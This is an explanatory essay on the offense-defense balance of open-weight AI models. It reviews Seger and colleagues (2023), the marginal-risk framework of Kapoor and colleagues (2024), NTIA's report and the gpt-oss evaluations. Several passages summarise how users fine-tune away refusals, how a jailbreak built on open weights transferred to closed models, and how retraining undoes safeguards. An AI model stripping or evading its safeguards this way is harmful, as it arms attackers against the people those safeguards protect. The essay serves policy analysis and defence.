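# Whether open-weight AI models help attackers or defenders more

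## Open weights, and what it means for a release to favour attackers or defenders

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, such as writing text, answering questions or producing images. What the model learns is stored in a very large set of numbers called weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer puts online for anyone to download, so criminals and the people working to stop them can both run and alter it.

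Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. Two papers frame much of the debate. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that release increasingly favours attackers as models grow more capable. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) asks how much a release adds to existing risk.

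### What a developer gives away with the weights

Weights determine how a model turns an input, such as a description of a picture, into an output, such as the picture itself. Running the model also takes its architecture, the code that lays out its structure, and inference code, which applies the weights to a new input. Inference code is the easiest of these to obtain. Seger and colleagues note that outside developers can write their own or have a chatbot write it.

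The weights are the most expensive part of a model to produce. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, took 3.3 million hours on high-end processors, or about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A model's weights usually fit in a file of less than 256 gigabytes at the time, and anyone who downloads such a file gets the result of the training for free. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose, for far less than it costs to build one from scratch.

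Many people call open-weight models "open source", a term borrowed loosely from software. Since 1998, open-source software has meant software whose licence meets ten criteria, including free access to the source code and no discrimination between users. The licence for Meta's Llama 2 restricts commercial use by the largest companies and forbids using the model's output to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, objected to Meta's use of the term.

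For security, what a developer publishes matters more than the licence. A programmer with a program's source code can find the faulty line and rewrite it. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody can read in that way, and a developer may publish the weights while keeping the training data and training code private.

### Five properties of open-weight models

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. The most obvious is broader access. A developer may restrict who can download a model, but this is hard to enforce. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of the original LLaMA to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and someone soon leaked them online. Skill and computing power still limit what people can do with a model once they have it.

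Open-weight models are also easier to customize. Users can fine-tune them for a rare language or a medical speciality, or to remove their refusals. After Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users bypassed its filters and spread pornographic images, some of them resembling real people who had not consented. Users can also run open-weight models on their own hardware, so they don't have to send any data to the developer. This privacy is useful to hospitals and banks with confidential records, but also to people planning crimes.

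These three properties help both sides, while the other two mostly help attackers. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because existing copies keep working and users can pass them on. Kapoor and colleagues write that "open release of model weights is irreversible". The developer also cannot see, by default, what people do with the model. Companies that host open-weight models for others may be able to help with monitoring, but they cannot see what happens on a private machine. Permanence also helps defenders, because a downloaded model stays available for as long as a researcher needs it, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which makes it impossible to repeat a study.

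### From weapons to published knowledge

Sorting properties in this way does not settle which side gains more, so researchers have turned to the offense-defense balance, a concept from international relations that describes the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Scholars first applied it to weapons such as the machine gun. The balance can change for a given technology. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks on software flaws. In both, growing investment favoured offence while investment was low and defence once it was high enough.

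Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied the concept to scientific knowledge rather than weapons. They compare how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to prevent the misuse. Which effect is larger depends on the setting. They cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing software code tends to help defenders, since flaws in it are hard to hide and outside programmers can improve it. An army, by contrast, has no such reason to publish a map of its land mines.

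On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, meaning whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. The more likely attackers are to discover it themselves or learn it from one another, the less difference the publication makes. Researchers sometimes also argue that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that most of it is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count these arguments because every group could make them. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. Their approach differs somewhat from the 2024 paper's idea of marginal risk, which compares a release with what people can already get.

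Research helps attackers who didn't already have the knowledge only to the extent that they find it, understand it and can apply it. Applying it may require money, equipment or further know-how. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge. For example, they may learn how to evade a detection system from its design.

Both considerations apply to defenders as well. A publication may give them a technical insight, or it may simply raise the alarm. An alarm is valuable where a system has many hidden weaknesses and redundant where everyone can see the one obvious way to misuse it. Beyond that, three things decide how much defenders can make of a publication:

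- Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will start working on a defence once they know of the problem.
- Availability of solutions: whether a superficial change removes the weakness or it lies in the fundamentals of the system, and whether the attack is so powerful that it overwhelms any defence.
- Cost of spreading a solution: whether one organisation can impose it centrally, as when the owner of a website changes its code, or a large population has to act.

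A publication most helps people who can apply its knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. People with very little skill cannot use it, and the most capable would have worked out its contents unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made attack code extends this range down to people with hardly any expertise, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it up to nearly everyone else. Weights matter most to actors who cannot afford to train a model. An open-weight release should therefore change little for a rich state and a good deal for a small group with some technical ability, whether that group is a criminal gang or a hospital's security team.

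### A software flaw and a master key

Shevlane and Dafoe use the factors to explain why fields differ so much in what they publish. New software flaws keep appearing and are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so an attacker may well find one without help, and secrecy protects little. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. This makes a reasonable case for publishing flaws, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

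Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, described a flaw with no such remedy. Many offices, dormitories and apartment buildings use locks that open both to their own key and to a master key that opens every door. Blaze showed that anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key, using a metal file and fewer than ten blank keys. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand in every affected building and losing a convenience the owners had paid for. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a case where a solution is so hard to spread that publishing the flaw loses much of its defensive value.

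The flaw's history complicates Shevlane and Dafoe's example. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, an essay from the same month, Blaze reported many angry letters from locksmiths, most of whom said both that everybody already knew the trick and that it was too dangerous to publish. By his account, the trade had known of it for over half a century without warning customers, and burglars and students had long been getting hold of master keys. If that is right, many attackers already knew of the flaw and the people who relied on the locks did not. Publication then favoured defenders on counterfactual possession, even though it could offer them no cheap fix. The factors can favour different sides in a single case, and Shevlane and Dafoe leave open how to weigh them.

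In other fields, publishing research favours attackers more. Research on how to make a new virus does little for defenders if it can't lead to a vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which had no vaccine. Publishing nuclear weapons research favours attackers even more, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

### GPT-2 and the borrowed analogy

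AI researchers took most of their ideas about publication from computer security, the field where openness has the strongest case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a much smaller version of the model. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented the decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

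The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, applied the same analogy and found reasons both to withhold the model and to release it. Releasing it without warning would resemble a zero-day, a software flaw that comes out before anyone has prepared for it, and holding it back would give people at least a couple of months to prepare. But Howard guessed that rebuilding the model would cost around $100,000, which a foreign power running a disinformation campaign could easily afford and a small organisation trying to expose the campaign could not. Howard saw no practical defence except the same tools, so withholding them would also hinder defenders, and Howard remained undecided.

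Others favoured release. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and *Grover* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that the model itself was the best detector of its articles, with 92% accuracy. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers defended sharing the weights with arguments familiar in security research. He argued that defenders have to study the attack, and that a serious adversary could train a similar model anyway, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, went further and rebuilt the full GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000 and stressed that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could do it.

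When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That is weak evidence about stronger models. Zellers had argued that the generators of 2019 were too crude and too hard to control to do much damage. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but it considered this too unreliable to use alone and conceded that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

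Shevlane and Dafoe object to the analogy with software flaws. The case for publishing those flaws is that they can then be patched, but much misuse of AI exploits weaknesses that nobody can patch. By the time of their paper, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. Such fraud exploits people's useful and deeply ingrained habit of recognising each other by voice. Detectors are of limited help because attackers can train their models to evade them, and checking every call for a fake voice would require surveillance, cost money and produce false alarms.

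They also doubt that defenders need publication as much as attackers do. They are often thinking of large platforms such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably make the relevant discoveries themselves, so publication adds little for them. Howard was thinking of small organisations that could not make those discoveries and had no money to train a model, so publication would help them a lot. Much of the disagreement over GPT-2 comes from the two sides having different defenders in mind.

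Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expect publication in AI to be bad for security, on balance, in a significant fraction of cases, and more so than in computer security. Seger and colleagues later worded this conclusion more strongly. The conclusion depends heavily on misuse that works through social interaction. By the same reasoning, digital systems are the easiest to repair at scale, so a model that finds software flaws should be better for defenders than one that clones voices.

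Their analysis also covers only security, and mainly deliberate attacks. It leaves out the benefits of openness for economic growth, science and outside scrutiny of AI companies. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these benefits could justify a publication that helps attackers more than defenders.

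## The 2023 argument that releasing highly capable models favours attackers

In 2023 Seger and colleagues applied Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to AI models more powerful than any that existed at the time. The paper has more than twenty authors, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. One of them, Ben Garfinkel, had earlier modelled the offense-defense balance with Dafoe. Seger and colleagues define a highly capable foundation model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often matching or beating a human. They are most concerned about extreme harm, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society.

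Seger and colleagues accept that openness had brought large net benefits up to then, in AI as well as in software. Their argument about future models rests on six premises:

1. Highly capable models could enable extreme harm, for instance by helping people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and train it to do harmful things it could not do before.
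3. Release teaches attackers about flaws in the model that they would not easily have found otherwise.
4. Fixing such flaws takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are often partial.
5. Fixes do not reliably reach the people who run the model, and some of those people have reasons to refuse them.
6. Other ways of sharing a model can deliver much of the benefit of release at less risk.

The paper concludes that developers should not release some highly capable models, at least at first. Developers cannot undo a release, but if they wait, they can still publish the weights once society has better defences. The paper gives no test for when that point has come.

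### The support for the premises

The premise about extreme harm was a forecast. Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. They cited Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had judged its models' effect on biological misuse "likely small today" but thought it might become serious within two or three years. Seger and colleagues considered it prudent to assume that the next generation could do extreme harm, though in a footnote they declined to predict how risky it would be.

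The premise about safeguards has better support, because users can bypass a model's filters and train away its refusals. Seger and colleagues concede that adding a new dangerous ability is harder, because it takes suitable data, computing power and skill. Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, with limited success. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that independent testers could undo even the best of these with very little further training (several hundred steps).

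Running a trained model is also cheap. Seger and colleagues estimate that renting the hardware to run the largest Llama 2 model cost about $4 an hour. An attacker may not need to run the model for long, because finding a single serious flaw in a critical system could be enough.

As evidence that release reveals flaws, the 2023 paper cites an attack that researchers developed using the weights of two open models. The attack also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private, so releasing one model can help attackers bypass the safeguards of others.

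These flaws are hard to fix because developers have a limited understanding of how their models work internally and may be unable to find the cause of a failure. Outputs also vary by chance, so it is difficult to rule out every bad answer. Some problems require changes in society rather than in the model.

When a company fixes a closed model, all its users get the fix. With an open-weight model, the company can only publish a better version and hope people switch. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise finds no way to ensure that every existing copy receives safety updates. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, because people often don't know their version is out of date, or find that the new one doesn't work with their other programs.

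Seger and colleagues add that users of AI models may not want the update. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to an AI model often removes something the user could do before. Their example is someone who makes nude art with an image generator and would lose that ability by updating. Such a person has a reason to keep the old version, and perhaps to keep quiet about its flaws, and criminals have a stronger reason to do so.

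### How much the argument establishes

Seger and colleagues state their conclusion more confidently in the paper's executive summary than in its body. In the summary, they write that the balance is "likely to skew more towards offense" as models become more capable. In the body, they call this conclusion tentative, because the balance varies with the model, its use and the components a developer releases, and because defences may improve. They are firm only that openness leans more towards offence in AI than in software.

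That comparison does not prove that attackers gain more overall. Seger and colleagues themselves say that publishing software often helps defenders more than attackers. Suppose that publishing a program's code helps defenders three times as much as attackers, and that releasing a model helps them twice as much. Releasing the model would be less favourable to defenders than publishing the code, but it would still help them more than attackers. Ruling this out would require an estimate of how much releasing a model helps each side, which Seger and colleagues do not offer.

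Seger and colleagues' recommendation can stand without this argument. They say only that some models will be too dangerous to release. That would be true if a single model could help someone kill thousands of people, even if most releases favoured defenders. Others have taken the paper to oppose openness more broadly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes its abstract under the heading "In Opposition to Opening Models". Seger and colleagues sum up their position as "make open-source decisions with care".

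### Two contests

The premises cover two contests that are easy to confuse. In the first, attackers look for ways past the model's safeguards, and the developer tries to close them. In the second, attackers compete with the rest of society, and both sides use the model as a tool. For example, a bank's security staff who use a model to search the bank's systems for weaknesses are competing with hackers, and it makes little difference to them whether the model's safeguards hold.

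The premises about flaws and fixes mainly concern the contest between attackers and the model's developer. They are convincing there, because the developer cannot correct the attackers' copies. Businesses that build on the model may also suffer. If a shop bases its customer-service assistant on an open-weight model, attackers can study the same weights to find ways to make the assistant misbehave, and the shop may never install a corrected version.

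But when safeguards fail, attackers gain abilities that everyone else also has. Whether this leaves society worse off depends on what the abilities are good for and how easily people can protect the targets. The difficulty of repairing the model is weak evidence about either.

### A model that finds software bugs

A model that is good at finding flaws in ordinary software, such as a web browser or a hospital's records system, can help attackers break in. It can also help the software's makers find and patch the same flaws. The reasons AI models are hard to fix don't apply here, because a programmer can patch ordinary code and users benefit from installing the patch. The premise that fixes are slow and partial therefore gives little reason to expect attackers to win in this case.

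The premise that fixes don't reach users still has some support. Seger and colleagues note that even with conventional open-source software, people who use it or build on it fail to install updates more often than not. The cause is usually neglect or incompatibility rather than refusal, but a hospital running unpatched software is exposed in either case. Attackers also have an advantage because they may need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can search a program before anyone else sees it, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's earlier model, heavy investment by both sides eventually favoured defence against attacks on software flaws.

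Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on how quickly each finds flaws and how quickly users install patches. The 2023 paper does not measure these speeds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats the claim that open-weight models favour attackers and treats cybersecurity as the chief concern. It relies partly on early polling in which experts lean towards offence having the advantage, at least in the short term. The polling records only what experts expect, and defenders could still gain the advantage in the long term.

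The effect of a release also depends on what defenders would have without it. If the developer of a closed model already lets software makers use it, publishing the weights would add little for them but a lot for attackers. For a bug-finding model, the case against release therefore depends mostly on the premise that defenders can get access in other ways.

The argument is stronger for a model that helps people make a pathogen, because people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. Developers may also find it easier to remove the dangerous knowledge from such a model. Casper and colleagues report that leaving certain material out of the training data has significantly reduced what models know about topics relevant to biological weapons. They leave open whether this can work for abilities as intertwined as attacking and defending computers.

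### Sharing a model without its weights

With staged release, a developer offers increasingly powerful versions of a model through its own service and watches how people use each one. Seger and colleagues treat this as a test. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, people will probably misuse an open version, where they can remove those safeguards. The test makes users wait longer for the model's benefits, and competitors who skip it may take the market. It also works less well if the service restricts retraining, because the developer then learns little about what people would do with the weights.

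Structured access gives chosen outsiders limited, supervised use of a model. A researcher who measures how a model behaves can often do so by sending it questions, while one who studies its internal workings needs nearly full access. For researchers who need more than a public service offers, Seger and colleagues suggest either a special service that permits more flexible retraining or a download for vetted recipients. Each downloaded copy could carry a unique fingerprint, but it could still leak, as the original LLaMA did.

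They also want independent auditors to test models before release. In an early example, the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before OpenAI launched it. Safety bounties pay members of the public who report new failures. OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for reports on ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions, but few revealed problems that its own testers had missed.

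Seger and colleagues admit that these methods do not replace every benefit of open release. Open release is especially useful for finding new applications, because many people can adapt the model without asking permission. Seger and colleagues think it does less to spread power than its supporters hope, since few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models. The premise that alternatives deliver "much" of the benefit is therefore more plausible for testing a model's safety than for building things with it.

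Some of their recommendations would apply even to developers who intend to publish weights. These developers should first test what the model can do after someone has modified it for misuse, and standards bodies should work out which components are safe to share. Where the stakes are high enough, governments should enforce such rules through liability for harm or regulation such as licences. Liability is more flexible, but it can't stop a release in advance, and it is hard to apply to the developer when a criminal used the model to cause the harm. Seger and colleagues also warn that companies may use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

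### Who gets to defend

One objection to these alternatives is that the developer decides who may use the model and for what. Seger and colleagues raise much of this themselves. A company might hire a friendly auditor or favour researchers who serve its commercial interests, and even an independent researcher can study only what the company's permissions allow. Seger and colleagues propose that governments consider making audits mandatory and that a body representing several groups oversee researchers' access. They suggest that the government's Frontier AI Taskforce might do this in Britain.

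This is a reasonable answer for people who study the model. Auditors, safety researchers and bounty hunters look for flaws in it, which helps the developer against attackers. But a hospital's security team wants to use the model to protect the hospital's systems. There are probably too many such teams for a committee to vet one by one, and an ordinary account may not be enough for them. Brookings, an American think tank, points out that the safeguards on closed models can make it impossible to use them to find and patch security holes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how commercial models blocked the company's requests while it was investigating an attack, so it used an open-weight model instead.

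NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. That is a good reason to give defenders capable models, but it doesn't show that the weights have to be public. A developer could instead verify security teams and relax the safeguards for them. This would be hard to do quickly enough for a team already under attack, and without leaving out the small organisations that Howard had in mind in 2019. If developers can't do it, the premise about alternatives is false for cybersecurity, and the case against releasing a bug-finding model is much weaker.

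### Later positions

Elizabeth Seger, the lead author, has since put more weight on the benefits of openness. She was one of eighteen signatories of the joint paper *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which describes open models as a positive and lasting part of AI. The signatories knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have, though they called this judgement tentative. They still wanted "precautionary friction", such as staged release or structured access, for some future models. This is compatible with the 2023 argument, which was also about future models. But they also questioned how often closed models are safer in practice, because developers' monitoring was still immature and uneven. If monitoring often fails, keeping the weights private protects less than the 2023 paper assumes.

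In 2025 Seger and Jamie Hancock wrote *The Open Dividend* for Demos, a British think tank, with support from Mozilla. According to Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025), the report argues that Britain must embrace openness to thrive in AI.

Seger also co-wrote the 2026 paper on technical safeguards, as did Rishi Bommasani, who co-led the 2024 paper on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues favour a balance of open and closed models and call it unclear how much more risk open weights pose than closed ones. They also examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report of tests on versions modified for misuse, and none of the ten developers mentioned staged release. Such testing and staged release were two of the main practices that Seger and colleagues had recommended. Some developers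 may have adopted them without saying so.

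## The 2024 marginal-risk framework and its baselines

Seger and colleagues argued that releasing highly capable models favours attackers, but they did not estimate how much a release helps each side. Kapoor and colleagues set out what such an estimate would need. Their central idea is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond a stated baseline, such as web search, closed models or earlier open-weight models. For example, a model adds little risk if it only repeats biology that anyone can read on Wikipedia.

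The paper has 25 authors, many at universities and a few at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. It covers only intentional misuse and leaves aside scenarios in which AI systems seize control.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. They ask researchers to take six steps for each kind of misuse:

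1. **Threat identification:** say what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state.
2. **Existing risk:** describe how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. **Existing defences:** describe what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk:** show what open-weight models add, given those risks and defences.
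5. **Ease of defending against new risks:** estimate how defences will adapt, including those that use the models themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions:** state what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve.

Existing defences can greatly affect how much harm a model adds. Email filters catch many scam messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a model that writes such messages may add little harm. But police who investigate child abuse images have limited staff, and a large number of generated images could overwhelm them.

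The framework covers defenders' use of a model only in its fifth step. An analysis that stops at the fourth step can show that a release helps attackers or changes nothing, but not that it helps defenders more than attackers.

### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review seven studies and judged six of them incomplete. Each study covered a different misuse: spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people who had not consented, and child sexual abuse images.

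The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff on child abuse images. They measured the existing problem and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied. They also showed that most of the generated images came from the Stable Diffusion models, and explained why watermarks and monitoring work poorly once the weights are public.

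The review of Seger and colleagues covers only what they wrote about cybersecurity. It found three steps partly done and three missing:

| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Partial | They describe the creation of malware in very broad terms and name no clear attackers. |
| Existing risk | Missing | They do not discuss how common or harmful malware attacks already are. |
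| Existing defences | Partial | They mention examples such as bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) but not how well these work. |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Missing | They give no evidence that open models have contributed to malware incidents, and no comparison with web search or closed models. |
| Ease of new defence | Partial | They discuss bounties and staged release but not the use of language models for defence. |
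| Uncertainty and assumptions | Missing | They call their view of the offense-defense balance tentative but do not examine it for cybersecurity. |

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it doesn't show on its own that open models add risk. The lack of past incidents is a weak objection to Seger and colleagues, who were mainly forecasting what future models would do. The missing comparison is a stronger objection, because a forecast also needs a baseline. Anyone who predicts that a future open-weight model will help criminals write malware also has to say what the same criminals could do with the closed models of that time.

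### Software flaws and faked images

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. The first is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. They treat malware creation as a separate threat, so their conclusion about vulnerability detection does not directly contradict Seger and colleagues.

Attackers had automated tools for finding software flaws long before language models. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders use the same tools to find flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that keeping a model closed would prevent much misuse, because requests to find flaws in code are often legitimate. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently reported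 flaw, both models found it. Defenders were also adding language models to their own tools, including OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzer. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time.

That verdict depends mainly on defenders continuing to have better access than attackers to the best tools. It also depends on defenders investing in using them, and on the offense-defense balance not changing dramatically as models improve. Relying on this last condition comes close to assuming the answer, because Seger and colleagues expect such a change. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about models much stronger than those of early 2024.

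An open-weight release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day, so defenders need some other advantage. They may have earlier access to stronger closed models or know their own systems better. Kapoor and colleagues mention the second advantage, noting that defenders can collect signals from their own systems and analyse them at a scale outsiders can't match.

The other case is fake sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. People had long made these with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 with older face-swapping methods, but open image models made it much easier. Someone with technical skill can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and people without any skill can then use the result. Developers of closed models can block such requests, but users of open models can easily remove the restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues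 judged the marginal risk considerable.

Casper and colleagues later reported that modified open-weight image models, rather than closed ones, had become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

Defence is difficult because many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and nobody can recall the copies. Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them. Their conclusion is about open image models as a group. One more model of the same quality might add very little risk, because the people who make these images already have what they need.

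### How the baseline can decide the answer

An example with invented numbers shows how much an estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose a certain kind of attack causes 10 units of harm a year when attackers have only web search. Closed models raise this to 14, and earlier open-weight models raise it to 18. A developer then releases a new open-weight model, and harm rises to 20. If defenders also use the new model well, harm instead falls to 17.

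| Baseline | Harm at baseline | Marginal risk if harm becomes 20 | Marginal risk if harm becomes 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Closed models also available | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Earlier open-weight models also available | 18 | 2 | −1 |

A release favours attackers if its marginal risk is positive and defenders if it is negative. In the last column, the sign depends on the baseline, because harm is 3 higher than in a world with only closed models but 1 lower than on the day before the release.

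Both figures are correct, but they apply to different questions. The bottom row is relevant to a developer deciding whether to publish this one model, because it shows what the decision would change. The middle row is relevant to whether open weights have made the world safer, and the top row to whether AI in general has.

The developer may also be able to offer the same model as a closed service. Suppose defenders could use the service almost as well as the weights while attackers got less out of it, so that harm fell to 16. Publishing the weights would then be better than doing nothing but worse than offering the service. Seger and colleagues' case for structured access depends on this comparison. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for the comparison, but warn against assuming that a closed service is safe, since users can get around its safeguards.

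The size of any increase in risk matters, as well as whether there is one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines, including human performance. NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications, combined three baselines in its 2024 report to President Biden, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report's background chapter, *AI Model Weights*, counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds all three: the risk from closed models, from other technology and from open-weight models already released. In the example, only the increase from 18 to 20 would count.

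### Small steps and other developers

If each developer compares its model only with the latest ones, small increases in harm can add up unnoticed. Five releases that each add 2 units of harm add 10 in total, yet every developer can truthfully report a small increase. The *International AI Safety Report* warned of this "boiling frog" problem in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the warning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous one, especially because nobody can withdraw the weights later.

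Harm accumulates in this way only if each model has abilities that the earlier ones lacked. Five models with the same abilities might add only 2 units in total. Where harm accumulates, a limit on the total would help. If harm stands at 18 and the limit is 25, three releases that add 2 each can go ahead, but a fourth cannot. However, the total is hard to measure. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk.

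A more modest remedy is to keep an old baseline alongside the new one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

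A more basic objection follows from Shevlane and Dafoe's refusal to count what others have published or will soon publish. Suppose five developers are each about to release equivalent models. Each can say its own release changes nothing because the other four will release theirs, but if all five held back, harm would stay at 18.

This objection is strongest against counting models that rivals have not yet released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The objection is weaker for models that are already online, because no decision made today can remove them. A developer who ignores them will overestimate how much good it does by withholding its own model. But a government or professional body setting a rule for the whole field has reason to follow Shevlane and Dafoe, since its rule will also shape the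 releases that later developers point to.

GovAI found that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind's framework for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. A developer can later restore the safeguards on a closed model, but not on one whose weights it has published.

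### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse. This finding is not evidence that the risk is low. It also doesn't settle what to do until there is more research, or whether developers should have to show that a release is safe or critics should have to show that it is dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues place much of the burden on those who want restrictions. They say governments should consider further measures if research shows a significant marginal risk, and should impose heavy duties on open developers only with sufficient justification. Seger and colleagues place more of the burden on developers, who they say should test their models before release and hold back the most dangerous ones.

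After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, and prepare to act if the risks grew.

NTIA recognised that waiting for evidence has a weakness, because proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its release. This is less of a problem if a closed model reaches the dangerous ability first, since governments then have some warning before open-weight models catch up. It is a serious problem if that gap is short or an open-weight model gets there first.

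The evidence needed to justify a policy should probably depend on how much the policy demands of developers. Testing a model before release is a modest demand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers should not release open-weight models without it. A ban on publishing demands much more, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence. But if a single misuse could kill thousands of people, waiting for proof of actual harm would be a mistake.

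Even a complete estimate of marginal risk would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. A release that slightly increases fraud might still be worthwhile if it also improves medical care.

They also say it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of. Developers could look for these risks after release, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that, of the companies it assessed, only Meta had committed to doing so.

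### From gpt-oss to the 2026 frameworks

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified OpenAI's gpt-oss models for misuse and compared them with three existing open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The modified models performed worse than o3 overall, and in biology they were at most slightly ahead of the open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added minimal marginal risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

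The comparison with o3 partly answers the worry about small steps. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, so o3 served as a fixed limit as well as a baseline. The comparison with open-weight models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues had not modified the rival models for misuse. They tested only what attackers might gain, so in the invented example they would have looked for the rise from 18 to 20 and could not have detected a fall to 17.

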